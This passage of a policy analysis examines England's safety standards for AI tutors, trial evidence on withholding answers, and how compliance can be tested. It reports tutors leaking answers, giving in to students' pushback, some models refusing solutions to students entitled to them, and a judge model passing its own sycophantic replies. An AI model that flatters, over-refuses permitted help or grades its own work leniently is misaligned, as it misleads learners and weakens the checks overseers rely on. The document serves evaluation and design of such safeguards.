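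England's education ministry expects products not to give "complete worked examples by default." But someone who has never seen a quadratic equation may be unable to attempt a first step, and beginners often learn a procedure better by studying a full solution than by trying to work one out, which psychologists call the worked-example effect. The words "by default" seem to allow exceptions, but the only one the ministry names is reviewing prior knowledge, which helps students who have already met the material. The ministry also counts clicking a button to reveal a worked example as cognitive offloading, so a beginner who studies one carefully may appear in the teacher's report as avoiding work.

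Better drafting could solve most of this. The ministry could let a tutor work through a different problem in full and then ask the student to do the assigned one. For example, the tutor could solve 2*x* + 5 = 13 line by line before the student starts on 3*x* + 7 = 22. An examiner could check this fairly easily by comparing the two problems, though the ministry would have to say how similar they may be. This approach works less well for essays, because a student can adapt a complete model paragraph about one novel to another in a few minutes.

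Students with disabilities are a harder case. England's guidance says that filters should adjust to special educational needs, but its clauses on hints and solutions make no similar allowance. A student with a poor working memory may lose track of a method split across six hints. The listed signs of offloading could also be misleading. A student who dictates an answer in another program and pastes it into the box matches one item on the list, and so does a student with limited hand movement who relies on auto-complete to finish sentences.

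An exception for students with a documented need would help them, but every exception makes the rule more complicated. Kaplow, in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995), points out that complex rules control behavior better but are harder to understand and apply, and that some people will not bother to learn them. This exception would also require the tutor to know about a student's disability, which is sensitive information that a privacy rule might bar the supplier from collecting. A reasonable compromise would be to let a teacher switch on full examples for a student without telling the supplier why.

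### Vague clauses and exact ones

Vague clauses survive changes in technology. England's examples of offloading are all things a student does on a screen. A student who reads the problem aloud to a voice tutor and asks for the answer does none of them. Neither does a student who has another chatbot write the "attempt" and then retypes it. The ministry's general phrase, that the student is asking the system to do the work, covers the voice tutor without any amendment. (The retyped attempt would probably fool an examiner under either kind of clause.)

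Vague rules are also harder to evade. If a rule banned only the word "I," a supplier could call its tutor "your study buddy" and still imply that it is a person. A clause against implying personhood covers both.

The case for exact clauses is that people can test and dispute them. If a district rejects a tutor for saying "I think," the supplier can use the transcript to show that the tutor was correcting a student's sentence. A rejection for not being "viewpoint neutral" is much harder to contest, and the district next door may approve the same product. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education technology platforms, called for independent audits of how systems behave to replace compliance based on documents. Auditors can judge a system's behavior with much more confidence if the authority has specified what counts as a failure.

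A vague clause also gives power to whoever interprets it first, and in England suppliers have started offering interpretations. Third Space Learning, which sells an AI tutor called Skye, has written a guide for schools called *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*. For each of the 13 standards, it describes a strong answer from a supplier, a weak answer, and Skye's answer. The guide may help a busy principal, but the company is defining what counts as a strong answer when its own product is among those being judged.

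An authority should probably write a general clause that states the aim and, beneath it, exact clauses that an examiner can test. England does this for anthropomorphic design, with clauses on I-statements and avatars under a general one against implying personhood. The ministry says its list is a minimum and not exhaustive. An open-ended list is harmless in guidance, but if certification became compulsory, a supplier could pass every exact clause and still lose its certificate under the general one. Suppliers would reasonably want to know beforehand how officials interpret that general clause.

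### Asking the public for examples

England's ministry has tried to supply some of this meaning through examples. From September 14 to October 16, 2026, the ministry and the University of Oxford invited people anywhere in the world to submit imagined products or conversations. Each submission needed a picture, a description of up to 100 words, and a few points explaining why the example met the standards, failed them, or was an edge case. The Oxford Education Deanery was also due to host a workshop on the afternoon of October 12, where students in their last two years of school and teachers from across Oxfordshire would discuss realistic examples and contribute ideas to the same project.

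The organizers asked for hypothetical products and ruled out evaluations of real ones. This avoids disputes with suppliers and makes it easier for children to take part. But invented examples tend to be clearer than real conversations, in which a student may ask for help, complain, joke and make half an attempt within four messages. The edge cases should be the most useful part of the collection if the ministry says how it would decide them.

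Oxford promised an online collection of examples in November, in time to help the public respond to the consultation on certification, but it is unclear whether it has appeared. If not, parents and teachers are commenting on a safety scheme without knowing what the ministry would accept as a "genuine learner attempt."

Published examples could give a standard some of the advantages of a rule, because suppliers would learn what the standard means before they build anything. That depends on whether certifiers follow the examples. The call presents the collection as an aid to understanding, so a supplier that copied a "compliant" example exactly would still not be guaranteed a certificate.

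## Do the required behaviors help students?

A precisely worded rule can still require the wrong behavior. England's clauses on hints and attempts are based on the assumption that students learn more when a tutor holds back the answer. Researchers have tested this in quite a few trials, randomly assigning students to different tutors and then giving everyone the same exam. They have tested the clauses on human-like design, flattery and time limits much less.

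Broad summaries of this research can mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that pooled earlier results on AI in education. All 39 reported positive results, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Individual trials are a safer guide because a reader can see what the tutor did and what the researchers compared it with.

### When the chatbot does the work

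The Turkish trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which a journal published in 2025, is the best evidence for withholding answers. It took place at a large high school in fall 2023, with nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute math sessions, one group practiced without AI. Another used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, through a plain chat window. A third used GPT-4 as a tutor, with guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Everyone then took an exam without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results:

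| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 127% more | No different |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch." Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. They were therefore unlikely to notice the problem themselves.

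The tutor version largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practiced alone. The trial therefore supports withholding answers to prevent harm the AI would otherwise cause, but it does not show that a school gains anything by having the tutor. It also can't separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of the teachers' guidance, because the tutor version had both and no other group had either.

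GPT-4 is an old model, and it is hard to say how a current one would change the result. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which helps students who read its explanations but also makes copying its answers more tempting.

Later research mostly confirms the harm. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education. They counted 52 studies that could credibly test cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. AI seemed more likely to help when students used it to understand material, through explanations, guided practice or feedback, than when it produced work for them. Neither use consistently improved learning. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

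Two studies in the review show what can happen when AI does the work. In Barcaui (2025), 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation using either ChatGPT or ordinary study materials. The ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the other group, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Some of the difference in scores may be due to the shorter study time.

Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 3.2 million interactions on a math platform in the United States. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems. On supervised questions, their odds of solving a text problem fell about 25% relative to graph problems. The study did not randomly assign students to use ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another reason why they would do worse only on the problems that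 were easy to paste.

Most of the evidence comes from colleges. Only five of the 28 new studies of students took place in American K–12 schools, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether gains last. Google's charitable arm helped fund their review.

### Does coaching raise scores?

Some AI tutors have improved learning, not just avoided harming it. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had Harvard undergraduates take two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson on a test right afterward. However, the trial compared whole lessons, so the larger gain might come from any difference between them, including that the AI lesson let students set their own pace. Harvard undergraduates are also unusually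 good at studying on their own.

A larger trial in Sierra Leone had the same limitation. Google and its partner Fab AI had 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 use Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. The students worked in pairs, with objectives from their teachers and prompts that broke the work into steps. Walker and colleagues report a gain of 0.258 standard deviations over standard lessons, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already stronger at math gained more.

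The British trial is more informative about coaching itself. In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested LearnLM, a model Google had tuned for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Under its system prompt, the model had to question students until they found their own mistake, without revealing the answer. A human tutor checked every message before the student saw it.

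When students got a question wrong, some received a prewritten hint and others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM. With LearnLM, 93.0% then corrected their mistake, compared with 91.2% with a human tutor and 65.4% with the hint. On the first question of the next topic, the success rates were 66.2% after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after the hint. LearnLM's advantage over the hint is almost certainly real. Its 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, and LearnLM could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

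No group in the British trial had a tutor that simply gave answers, so the results can't show how much withholding answers mattered. Human tutors also changed about a quarter of the AI tutor's messages, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating students. One tutor described a typical student's response to another question: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" The good results therefore came from a questioning tutor with human supervision, and a supplier that copied only the system prompt might do worse.

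Students may also ignore a coaching tutor. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to ask guiding questions and withhold answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Earlier estimates of the gains from Khan Academy without AI were similar.

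Rules about how an AI tutor replies can do little for students who don't message it. Almost every student in Tennessee tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

### Hints or a full explanation

None of these trials compares a tutor that withholds answers with one that explains them. Two trials from 2026 come closer.

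Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, randomly assigned 199 American college students to two kinds of feedback from GPT-5 on 13 tasks about designing lessons with words and pictures. After a wrong answer, one group got encouragement and a hint, and saw the correct answer only if they failed again. The other group immediately saw the correct answer and an explanation. On a 20-point test afterward, the group that got immediate explanations averaged 11.24 and the group that got hints first averaged 10.40, after adjustment for starting scores. However, students who got hints first found their feedback more encouraging and better for their independence.

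Both groups in this trial had to submit an answer before they got any feedback, so the result is compatible with England's rule that a student must try first. It counts against progressive disclosure after that attempt, when the tutor stretches out the hints. If a student answers "3x = 29" for 3*x* + 7 = 22, the trial favors showing the full solution over giving another hint, though I would not rely on it too heavily for algebra homework.

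The students were 32 years old on average, most of the questions were multiple choice, and the test came right after the practice.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in the same Tennessee district, with more than 6,000 students in the right age group (grades 6 to 8). All of them used the same math software. The version without AI showed the full worked solution after each mistake, while the AI version had a tutor that walked students through the problem and avoided giving direct answers. A student who asked for help getting started had to choose between a correct first step and a plausible wrong one. Some students in each group also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

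Students with the tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. Among students who had to get three in a row right, those with the tutor did about three percentage points better a week later on the first type of problem they had practiced, though this result is only marginally significant. Among students without that requirement, the tutor made almost no difference. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" of positive value compared with no AI.

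Trials that made students wait for help are also inconclusive. In one listed by Walker and colleagues, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 97 graduate students write debugging hints. Students who had to write their own before seeing the AI's wrote better hints but scored no higher on the later test. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave some German university students a chatbot immediately and others only after ten minutes. The students who had to wait learned less, but did better than students with only a textbook.

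### Worked examples for beginners

England's default against complete worked examples conflicts with the worked-example effect, beginners' tendency to learn more from full solutions than from unaided attempts. The psychologist John Sweller, who studied the effect in algebra, argued that because working memory is limited, searching for a solution leaves little attention for learning the method. A student who has never solved an equation might try numbers in 3*x* + 7 = 22 until 5 works, and still not know why to subtract 7 from both sides.

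Research on feedback supports the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues cite a synthesis of 40 studies in which explanations helped much more than feedback that gave only the correct answer or only marked the student right or wrong. They also cite a study in which students with less prior knowledge benefited most.

AI can write useful explanations of this kind. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on four areas of math. Those who got help from ChatGPT, apparently as worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. In a trial with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step worked better than one that gave only the solution. Walker and colleagues attribute this trial to Blasco and Charisi (2025).

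One good reply from defenders of withholding answers is that a worked example helps only students who study it, and some just copy. Cao and colleagues cite research on older tutoring software in which some students clicked straight through to the last hint, which contained the answer, and learned less.

The other reply is based on "productive failure," a method in which students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. *DIY productive failure* (2019) reports that the method improved performance in a large undergraduate biology course, even compared with classes that already used well-developed active teaching. But because productive failure ends with a full explanation, it supports asking students for an attempt first, not withholding the solution after they have made one.

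Both replies are stronger for practice than for new material. A student who has had a week of lessons on equations should probably try the next one before seeing it solved, but a student who missed that week needs an example. The research suggests that England should add an exception for material the student has not yet learned.

### Human-like design, dependence and time limits

There is much less evidence for the rules on names, avatars and session length. None of the 52 studies that Walker and colleagues list compares a tutor that has a name or avatar with one that has neither, and none tests a limit on session length. Their repository consists mostly of education preprints, so relevant psychology research may exist elsewhere.

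The closest experiments tested software meant to give emotional support, and all the participants were university students. Cachia and colleagues (2025) gave some of 486 American undergraduates a well-being app for six weeks. The app improved resilience and feelings of belonging and reduced loneliness, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Chan and colleagues (2026) had 134 students spend two weeks either discussing social dilemmas with an AI companion or keeping a journal. The companions increased students' confidence in social situations.

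These results somewhat weaken the case for rules against simulated friendship, but they don't refute it. An AI companion might comfort a 20-year-old for two weeks and still lead a lonely 12-year-old to avoid other children for a year. Langreo (2026) reports in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that even the effects of AI on learning can differ with a child's age.

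Campaigners describe the evidence of harm as much stronger. Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy for school districts with no legal force of its own, calls the risks of cognitive and emotional harm to children "well documented." Its website cites a report in which the Brookings Institution judged the risks of AI in education greater than the benefits, and Common Sense Media's rating of Google's AI search as an unacceptable risk. These expert judgments may be right, but neither is an experiment on emotional dependence.

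Surveys have a different weakness, which is that a survey at a single point in time can't show which came first. If students who confide in chatbots are lonelier than their classmates, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely students may be more likely to seek out chatbots. Students in England's workshops disliked software that pretends to have feelings. Their preference is a reasonable basis for a rule, but it isn't evidence of harm.

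Students who barely use an AI tutor would hardly ever reach a time limit. The Tennessee students mostly ignored their tutor. In another study, students were supposed to use an AI tutoring program for two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. A limit might still matter for a few heavy users, who don't show up in averages, especially at home in the evening.

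Regulators need not wait for proof in all these cases. No ethics board should let researchers give children a tutor that tries to make them dependent, so the most direct experiment will probably never happen. But a supplier could safely compare "I can't give you the answer yet" with "This tool starts with hints" in a few hundred classrooms. This would be worth testing because the impersonal version may encourage students less. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, students who felt more encouraged scored higher, although this is only a correlation. The tutors in the British trial disagreed about warmth. One thought LearnLM's emojis seemed fake, and another missed being able to greet a returning student by name.

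### Flattery, distress and reports to teachers

The argument against flattery is that students need to hear when they are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, point out that a student trusts a tutor and rarely checks what it says, so a tutor that agrees with a mistake may reinforce it. They consider the objection that blunt correction can discourage students and sometimes worsen their performance, and answer that a tutor can be kind as long as it still corrects the error. This is sensible, but their experiments measured how models respond, not what students learn.

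There is indirect evidence that pleasing students and teaching them can conflict. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England study two texts. The students preferred using a chatbot to taking notes and thought it more helpful, but they understood and remembered more when they took notes. A supplier that adjusts its tutor to get better ratings from students could easily make it worse at teaching.

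None of the 52 studies tests whether students are safer when an AI tutor detects distress and alerts an adult. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) concludes that an AI mentor with rules for escalating safety concerns and a ban on supplying answers can help students manage their own learning, but it doesn't show whether the escalation rules protected anyone. The better justification for requiring alerts is that schools already expect adults to act when they learn that a child is in danger.

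England also wants teachers to get reports on how often students ask the tool to do their work. Lim and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 874 American teachers, some of whom could get AI summaries of their students' assignments. Students whose teachers had access to the summaries started and finished more assignments, but their scores did not improve.

### Verdicts

"Untested" in this table means that none of the 52 studies in the Stanford review tested the behavior.

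| Required behavior | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not do the student's work | Supported | Plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores in Turkey, and a tutor that withheld answers largely avoided this |
| Ask for an attempt before the full solution | Plausible | Copying does harm, but trials of delayed help gave mixed results |
| Give hints in stages after an attempt | Plausible | Adults learned less this way; middle school students may have learned slightly more |
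| Give no complete worked examples by default | Plausible for practice, doubtful for new material | Beginners often learn more from full examples |
| Do not flatter | Plausible | Students need correction, but no trial has compared flattering and honest tutors |
| Avoid "I," names and avatars | Untested | A safe experiment is possible |
| Do not simulate friendship | Untested with minors | Short trials with university students found some benefits |
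| Limit session length | Untested | Typical students in school trials used tutors very little |
| Notice distress and tell an adult | Untested | The justification comes from child protection |
| Report offloading to teachers | Untested | Similar reports increased completed work but not scores |

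## Can a test show whether a tutor complies?

Of the behaviors that education authorities require, refusing to do a student's work has the best evidence behind it and is among the easiest to test. One leaked answer is enough to show that a tutor breaks this rule. Testing cannot rule out future failures, so a supplier can at best show that failures were rare in the conversations it tried, with the model it was using at the time.

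### How suppliers make a model hold back

The cheapest method is to rely on the system prompt. A supplier can also use retrieval, in which software searches approved material, such as a textbook or a teacher's slides, and sends the model the relevant passages along with the student's question. Retrieval makes replies more accurate but doesn't determine how much they should reveal. Some suppliers have a second model check each reply before the student sees it. A developer can also train a model specifically for teaching, as Google did with LearnLM.

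Suppliers can combine these methods. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes four safeguards for Aila, a lesson-planning assistant for teachers from England's Oak National Academy. The first three are a detailed prompt, a check for attacks in incoming messages, and a separate program that compares Aila's output with a list of safety categories. The fourth is the teacher, who should review the material before using it in class. An AI tutor's replies usually get no such review, because the student reads each one as soon as it arrives.

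### A limit that the student cannot argue with

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two undergraduate programming courses. Pisan considers a system prompt necessary but not sufficient, because one prompt has to make the tutor warm, accurate and unwilling to reveal answers, and these aims interfere with one another when a student presses for the answer.

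The design ranks help on eight levels. The lowest is encouragement with no new content, the middle levels include a leading question about the next step and a worked example of a different problem, and the highest is a full solution, which only an instructor can allow. Each reply then goes through these steps:

1. Ordinary program code sets the highest level of help allowed. It uses the student's record, including which topics the student has mastered and whether an exam is in progress, and never reads what the student typed.
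2. The software adds this limit to the model's instructions, and the model drafts a reply.
3. A detector removes any solution code from the draft.
4. If the situation is risky, a second model compares the draft with the limit. It can approve the draft, send it back for one rewrite or block it.

The tutor had to meet four conditions. No solution code could reach a student, and nobody could pass an exam by manipulating the software. When scripted students pressed for the answer, at least 95% of replies had to stay within the limit. Finally, the second model could send back no more than 5% of the replies to honest students' requests. Pisan included this last condition because students who find a tutor too restrictive will go back to an ordinary chatbot.

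Each test run used about two dozen scripted messages and cost less than a dollar. In the first run, only 54% of replies seemed to stay within the limit, and the second model sent back 43% of the replies to honest students. But half of the apparent violations were marking errors, because a stronger model marked the replies without the course material the tutor had cited and treated genuine citations as unsupported. The real compliance rate was about 77%.

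Pisan then addressed the cause of each failure, and each fix exposed a subtler failure. The tutor had been inventing citations because its instructions required it to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, even when the search had found nothing relevant. It also obeyed the ban on code but told students in plain words exactly which symbol was wrong. In the final run, every reply stayed within the limit, and the second model rejected none of the replies to honest students.

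Pisan does not claim that students learn more from this tutor, and no real students took part in the tests. Pisan also acknowledges that two dozen messages are no substitute for real use and that the models doing the marking can be wrong. The tutor was adjusted until it passed these scripts, so its perfect score may not carry over to other messages. Programming is also a favorable subject for such a test, because software can recognize code by its braces and semicolons but has no equally simple way to recognize that a tutor has given away the argument of an essay on *Macbeth*.

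### Deciding what kind of help to give

*EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) relies more on retrieval. Its tutor for beginning programmers classifies the student's question, searches instructor-approved material, and picks one of five responses: an explanation, a hint, help locating a bug, correction of a misconception, or a refusal with guidance. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes the reply. A separate model of a different type then checks each claim against the course material. If more than 20% of the claims lack support, or a leakage check finds that the reply gives away too much, Llama rewrites it once. If the rewrite also fails, the student gets a refusal with guidance.

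Two instructors and three teaching assistants wrote 600 test questions. The table shows how often each version gave away an answer when the course rules prohibited it.

| Version | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Full EduGuard | 9.8% |
| EduGuard without the checking model | 13.2% |
| EduGuard with Llama checking its own work | 16.4% |
| EduGuard without the rules on what each assignment allows | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a strong tutoring prompt | 22.7% |
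| Llama with a strong tutoring prompt | 25.4% |
| EduGuard without the step that picks the response | 27.0% |
| Llama with retrieval but no assignment rules or checks | 31.2% |

Picking the response first did the most to prevent leakage, since removing that step nearly tripled it. The checking model made more difference to accuracy, and without it the share of unsupported claims rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. Retrieval without rules did worst. In one example, the tutor found the instructions for a lab exercise and used them to write nearly all of the code.

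Stricter checking reduces unsupported claims but also interferes with more good replies. When Hossain and colleagues allowed only 10% of claims to lack support, unsupported claims fell to 3.8%, but the software refused or rewrote 18.6% of replies that had been fine. With a limit of 30%, it refused or rewrote only 5.4% of such replies, but unsupported claims rose to 7.0%. A rule that mentions only accuracy, as Florida's does, would push suppliers toward the stricter limit and more needless refusals.

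On 150 questions from public forums, EduGuard leaked 8.9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 19.6%. Hossain and colleagues also tried both tutors with ten undergraduates, who averaged 81.2% on a test after using EduGuard and 74.2% after GPT-4o-mini. They say this group is too small to show lasting learning. Whether withholding answers helps students learn is also a separate question from whether a tutor withholds them. They warn that their leakage figure is partly circular, because instructors' labels determine what counts as a leak, and one course may allow what another forbids.

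Both models in this comparison are small and fairly old, but a district might still reasonably ask whether a tutor "withholds answers" if it gives them away on one restricted question in ten. England's standards set no pass mark, so nobody can say whether EduGuard would comply.

### Long conversations

A tutor that handles one message well may still fail later in the conversation. In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 3,135 single messages and 2,820 longer conversations in math, physics and chemistry. Their measure of teaching failures averaged 17.7% for single messages and 77.8% for conversations. The researchers designed the conversations to bring out failures, so the second figure is not an estimate of what happens in classrooms. Still, a supplier who tests only single messages could badly underestimate the problem. Larger models were not reliably better.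 Within one family, increasing the size improved some results and worsened others.

Scripts are easy to run, and a supplier can repeat them exactly after every change, but they can't respond to an unexpected reply. If another model plays the student, the conversation can develop, but a model told to play a confused 12-year-old may not imitate a real child's confusion accurately. Transcripts of real students avoid this problem, but they contain sensitive data and exist only once students are using the tool.

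The bigger difficulty for regulators is that a benchmark may define failure differently from the rule. In an example from Hazra and colleagues, a student solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks, "Is *x* = 2?" They count it as unsafe for the tutor to reply that *x* is 5 and show the steps, and say it should have the student substitute 2 and check. Under England's standards, however, the student's question might count as a genuine attempt, in which case a tutor could show the full solution and comply with the standards but fail the benchmark.

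### Matching the reply to what the student knows

*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) judges a tutor's reply by which concepts the student has mastered, so the same reply can be judged differently for different students. It maps 211 concepts in linear algebra and shows which ones a student has to learn before others. The map also gives the concepts each question requires. A tutor may give the solution only if the student has mastered all of them. Otherwise, it should ask about a missing concept, preferably one the student is ready to learn.

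For example, suppose a student asks for the eigenvalues of a small matrix, which are calculated using determinants. If the student has never learned determinants, the tutor should withhold the solution and ask about determinants first. If the student has mastered everything involved, the tutor should answer, because more questions would waste the student's time.

Zhao and colleagues created 9,087 pairs of simulated students and questions and tested 14 models, giving them a tutoring prompt where needed. These are some of the results from ordinary conversations:

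| Model | Withheld the solution when the student lacked a concept | Gave the solution when the student had mastered them all |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 18% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 1% |
| SocraticLM-8B | 5% | 98% |

A test that measured only leakage would rank Flash-Lite first and Qwen3-80B close behind, even though both withheld the solution from nearly every student. A regulator that wants useful tutors has to measure both columns. SocraticLM's developers trained it specifically to teach by asking questions, so its result is also a reason for caution about relying on training. Almost every model gave away more answers when students pressed for them.

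Excessive refusal largely disappeared when Zhao and colleagues added a program that compares the question with the student's record and then chooses between answering and teaching. In ordinary conversations, every model with this program gave a solution to every student who qualified for one. The researchers acknowledge that linear algebra has an unusually clear order of topics and that their simulated students either know a concept completely or not at all. They also could not test commercial study modes directly, so they used prompts meant to imitate those modes.

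Pisan's tutor does nearly the opposite, giving less help to students who have mastered more so that they have to work harder. England's standards expect both strong and weak students to make an attempt, except in cases such as reviewing prior knowledge. All three approaches are defensible, but a tutor tuned to one could fail a test based on another.

### Sycophancy and unreliable judges

It is fairly easy to tell whether a tutor has given away *x* = 5, but sycophancy is harder to judge because a tutor that kindly corrects a student can sound like one that politely gives in. Kasneci and Kasneci's test for sycophancy starts from 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including math, biology and economics. A student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again, with only the last reply counting. The student sounds more or less confident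 and pushes back in one of three ways: by citing notes or a teacher, by asking not to be told they are wrong, or by using advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson. Combining these variations with the misconceptions gives 3,240 conversations.

On the portion reserved for final testing, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave in during about 14% of conversations. GPT-5.2 was more likely to give in to emotional appeals (18.1%, compared with 8.9% for Claude), while Claude was more likely to give in to jargon (17.9%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2). A school that compared only their overall scores would miss this difference. The test also covers only part of what England means by sycophancy, since a tutor that corrected every mistake but called every student brilliant would pass.

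The same two models judged the replies, and their results showed how unreliable such judges can be. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies as sycophantic and Claude flagged 634. GPT-5.2 passed all of its own replies, including 322 that counted as sycophantic in the final results. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 replies on which the models disagreed and judged 520 of them sycophantic.

The judge models could also be wrong when they agreed. The human reviewers overturned 10 of 98 replies that both models had passed. If that share held for all the replies that both passed, the true rate of sycophancy would be above 20% instead of 14%.

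Pisan lists other known problems with using language models as judges. The models may favor longer answers, answers in a particular position or their own writing, and they may give different verdicts on the same reply. A written scoring guide and a judge from a different model family than the tutor both help, but someone still has to compare a sample of the verdicts with human ones.

Human raters are slower and also disagree. Three teaching assistants practiced together before rating EduGuard's replies. Their agreement was 0.81 on whether a reply was correct but only 0.74 on whether it gave the right amount of help, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. England's clause on progressive disclosure depends on the second judgment.

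### What 300 clean conversations prove

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier runs 300 test conversations and finds no leaked answers. If the tutor really leaks answers in 1% of conversations, each conversation has a 0.99 chance of being clean. The chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the tutor would pass the test about one time in 20. By the usual statistical convention, the supplier can rule out leak rates above roughly 1%, but not a rate close to 1%, which would mean about 10,000 leaked answers over a million conversations.

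If a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the true failure rate. Pisan's perfect score on about two dozen messages is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, a supplier would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

Generating 30,000 conversations may be affordable. At Pisan's price of less than a dollar for two dozen messages, 30,000 messages would cost at most about $1,250, though full conversations would cost more. Marking them is harder, because no district could read 30,000 conversations and a model would have to judge most of them. If GPT-5.2 failed as often as it did in the sycophancy test, and judged its own replies the same way, the supplier could report a perfect score despite more than 4,000 failures in the transcripts.

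The calculation is also valid only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. If the scripts cover only algebra and half the students ask about essays, even 30,000 tests without a violation provide little evidence of how the tutor handles questions about essays.

### Why most distress alerts would be false

For distress, a test has to measure both the students the software misses and the students it flags by mistake. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other sessions, and that one session in 1,000 involves a student in real distress. These figures are also illustrative. In 100,000 sessions, the results would be:

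| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in distress | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other sessions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts, about 4%, would be right. The detector is not especially bad, but distress is so rare in this example that a small error rate among the other students produces most of the alerts. A school with 1,000 sessions a week would get about 21 alerts, and typically one would be real. A safeguarding lead might accept that workload at first but start skimming the alerts within a couple of months.

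A supplier could make the same detector look far better, without lying, by testing it on 500 distressed messages and 500 ordinary ones. The detector would raise 450 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98% of its alerts would be right. A school should therefore ask how common distress was in the test, or how many alerts to expect per 1,000 real sessions.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would make about 31% of alerts correct, but a less sensitive detector would usually miss more students. Those misses are hard to count because a student the software overlooks doesn't appear in any report. Specialists can test for misses by writing realistic messages, but for signs such as night-time use, they would have to simulate weeks of activity on an account.

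Existing benchmarks do little to show whether a tutor complies. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes how child-safety benchmarks define their categories. KORA's mental health category covers software that acts as a licensed clinician for a minor, but a tutor that never does this could still fail to notice that a student needs help. Safe-Child-LLM has a category for mental health crises but no published definition of it.

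### A benchmark for England

There does not yet seem to be a public benchmark that tests tutors directly against England's standards, but the government is working on something close. In April 2026, it announced in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* that its Incubator for AI was developing national benchmarks with hundreds of teachers, who would help write example classroom conversations and scoring criteria. In early July, the government's page *AI Classroom Tutors* still listed this work as in its "discovery" phase.

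The benchmarks will cover teaching quality as well as safeguarding, and are meant to ensure that the technology behind AI tools meets minimum standards before trials in schools. For now, the government does not intend to use them to tell schools which tools are suitable. That caution is reasonable because a model's score does not measure the product built on it. EduGuard leaked much less than the same Llama model with only a prompt, and a careless supplier could also make a good model worse.

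The examples the University of Oxford has been collecting could help with the scoring criteria, provided officials rule on the edge cases first.

### Why test results expire

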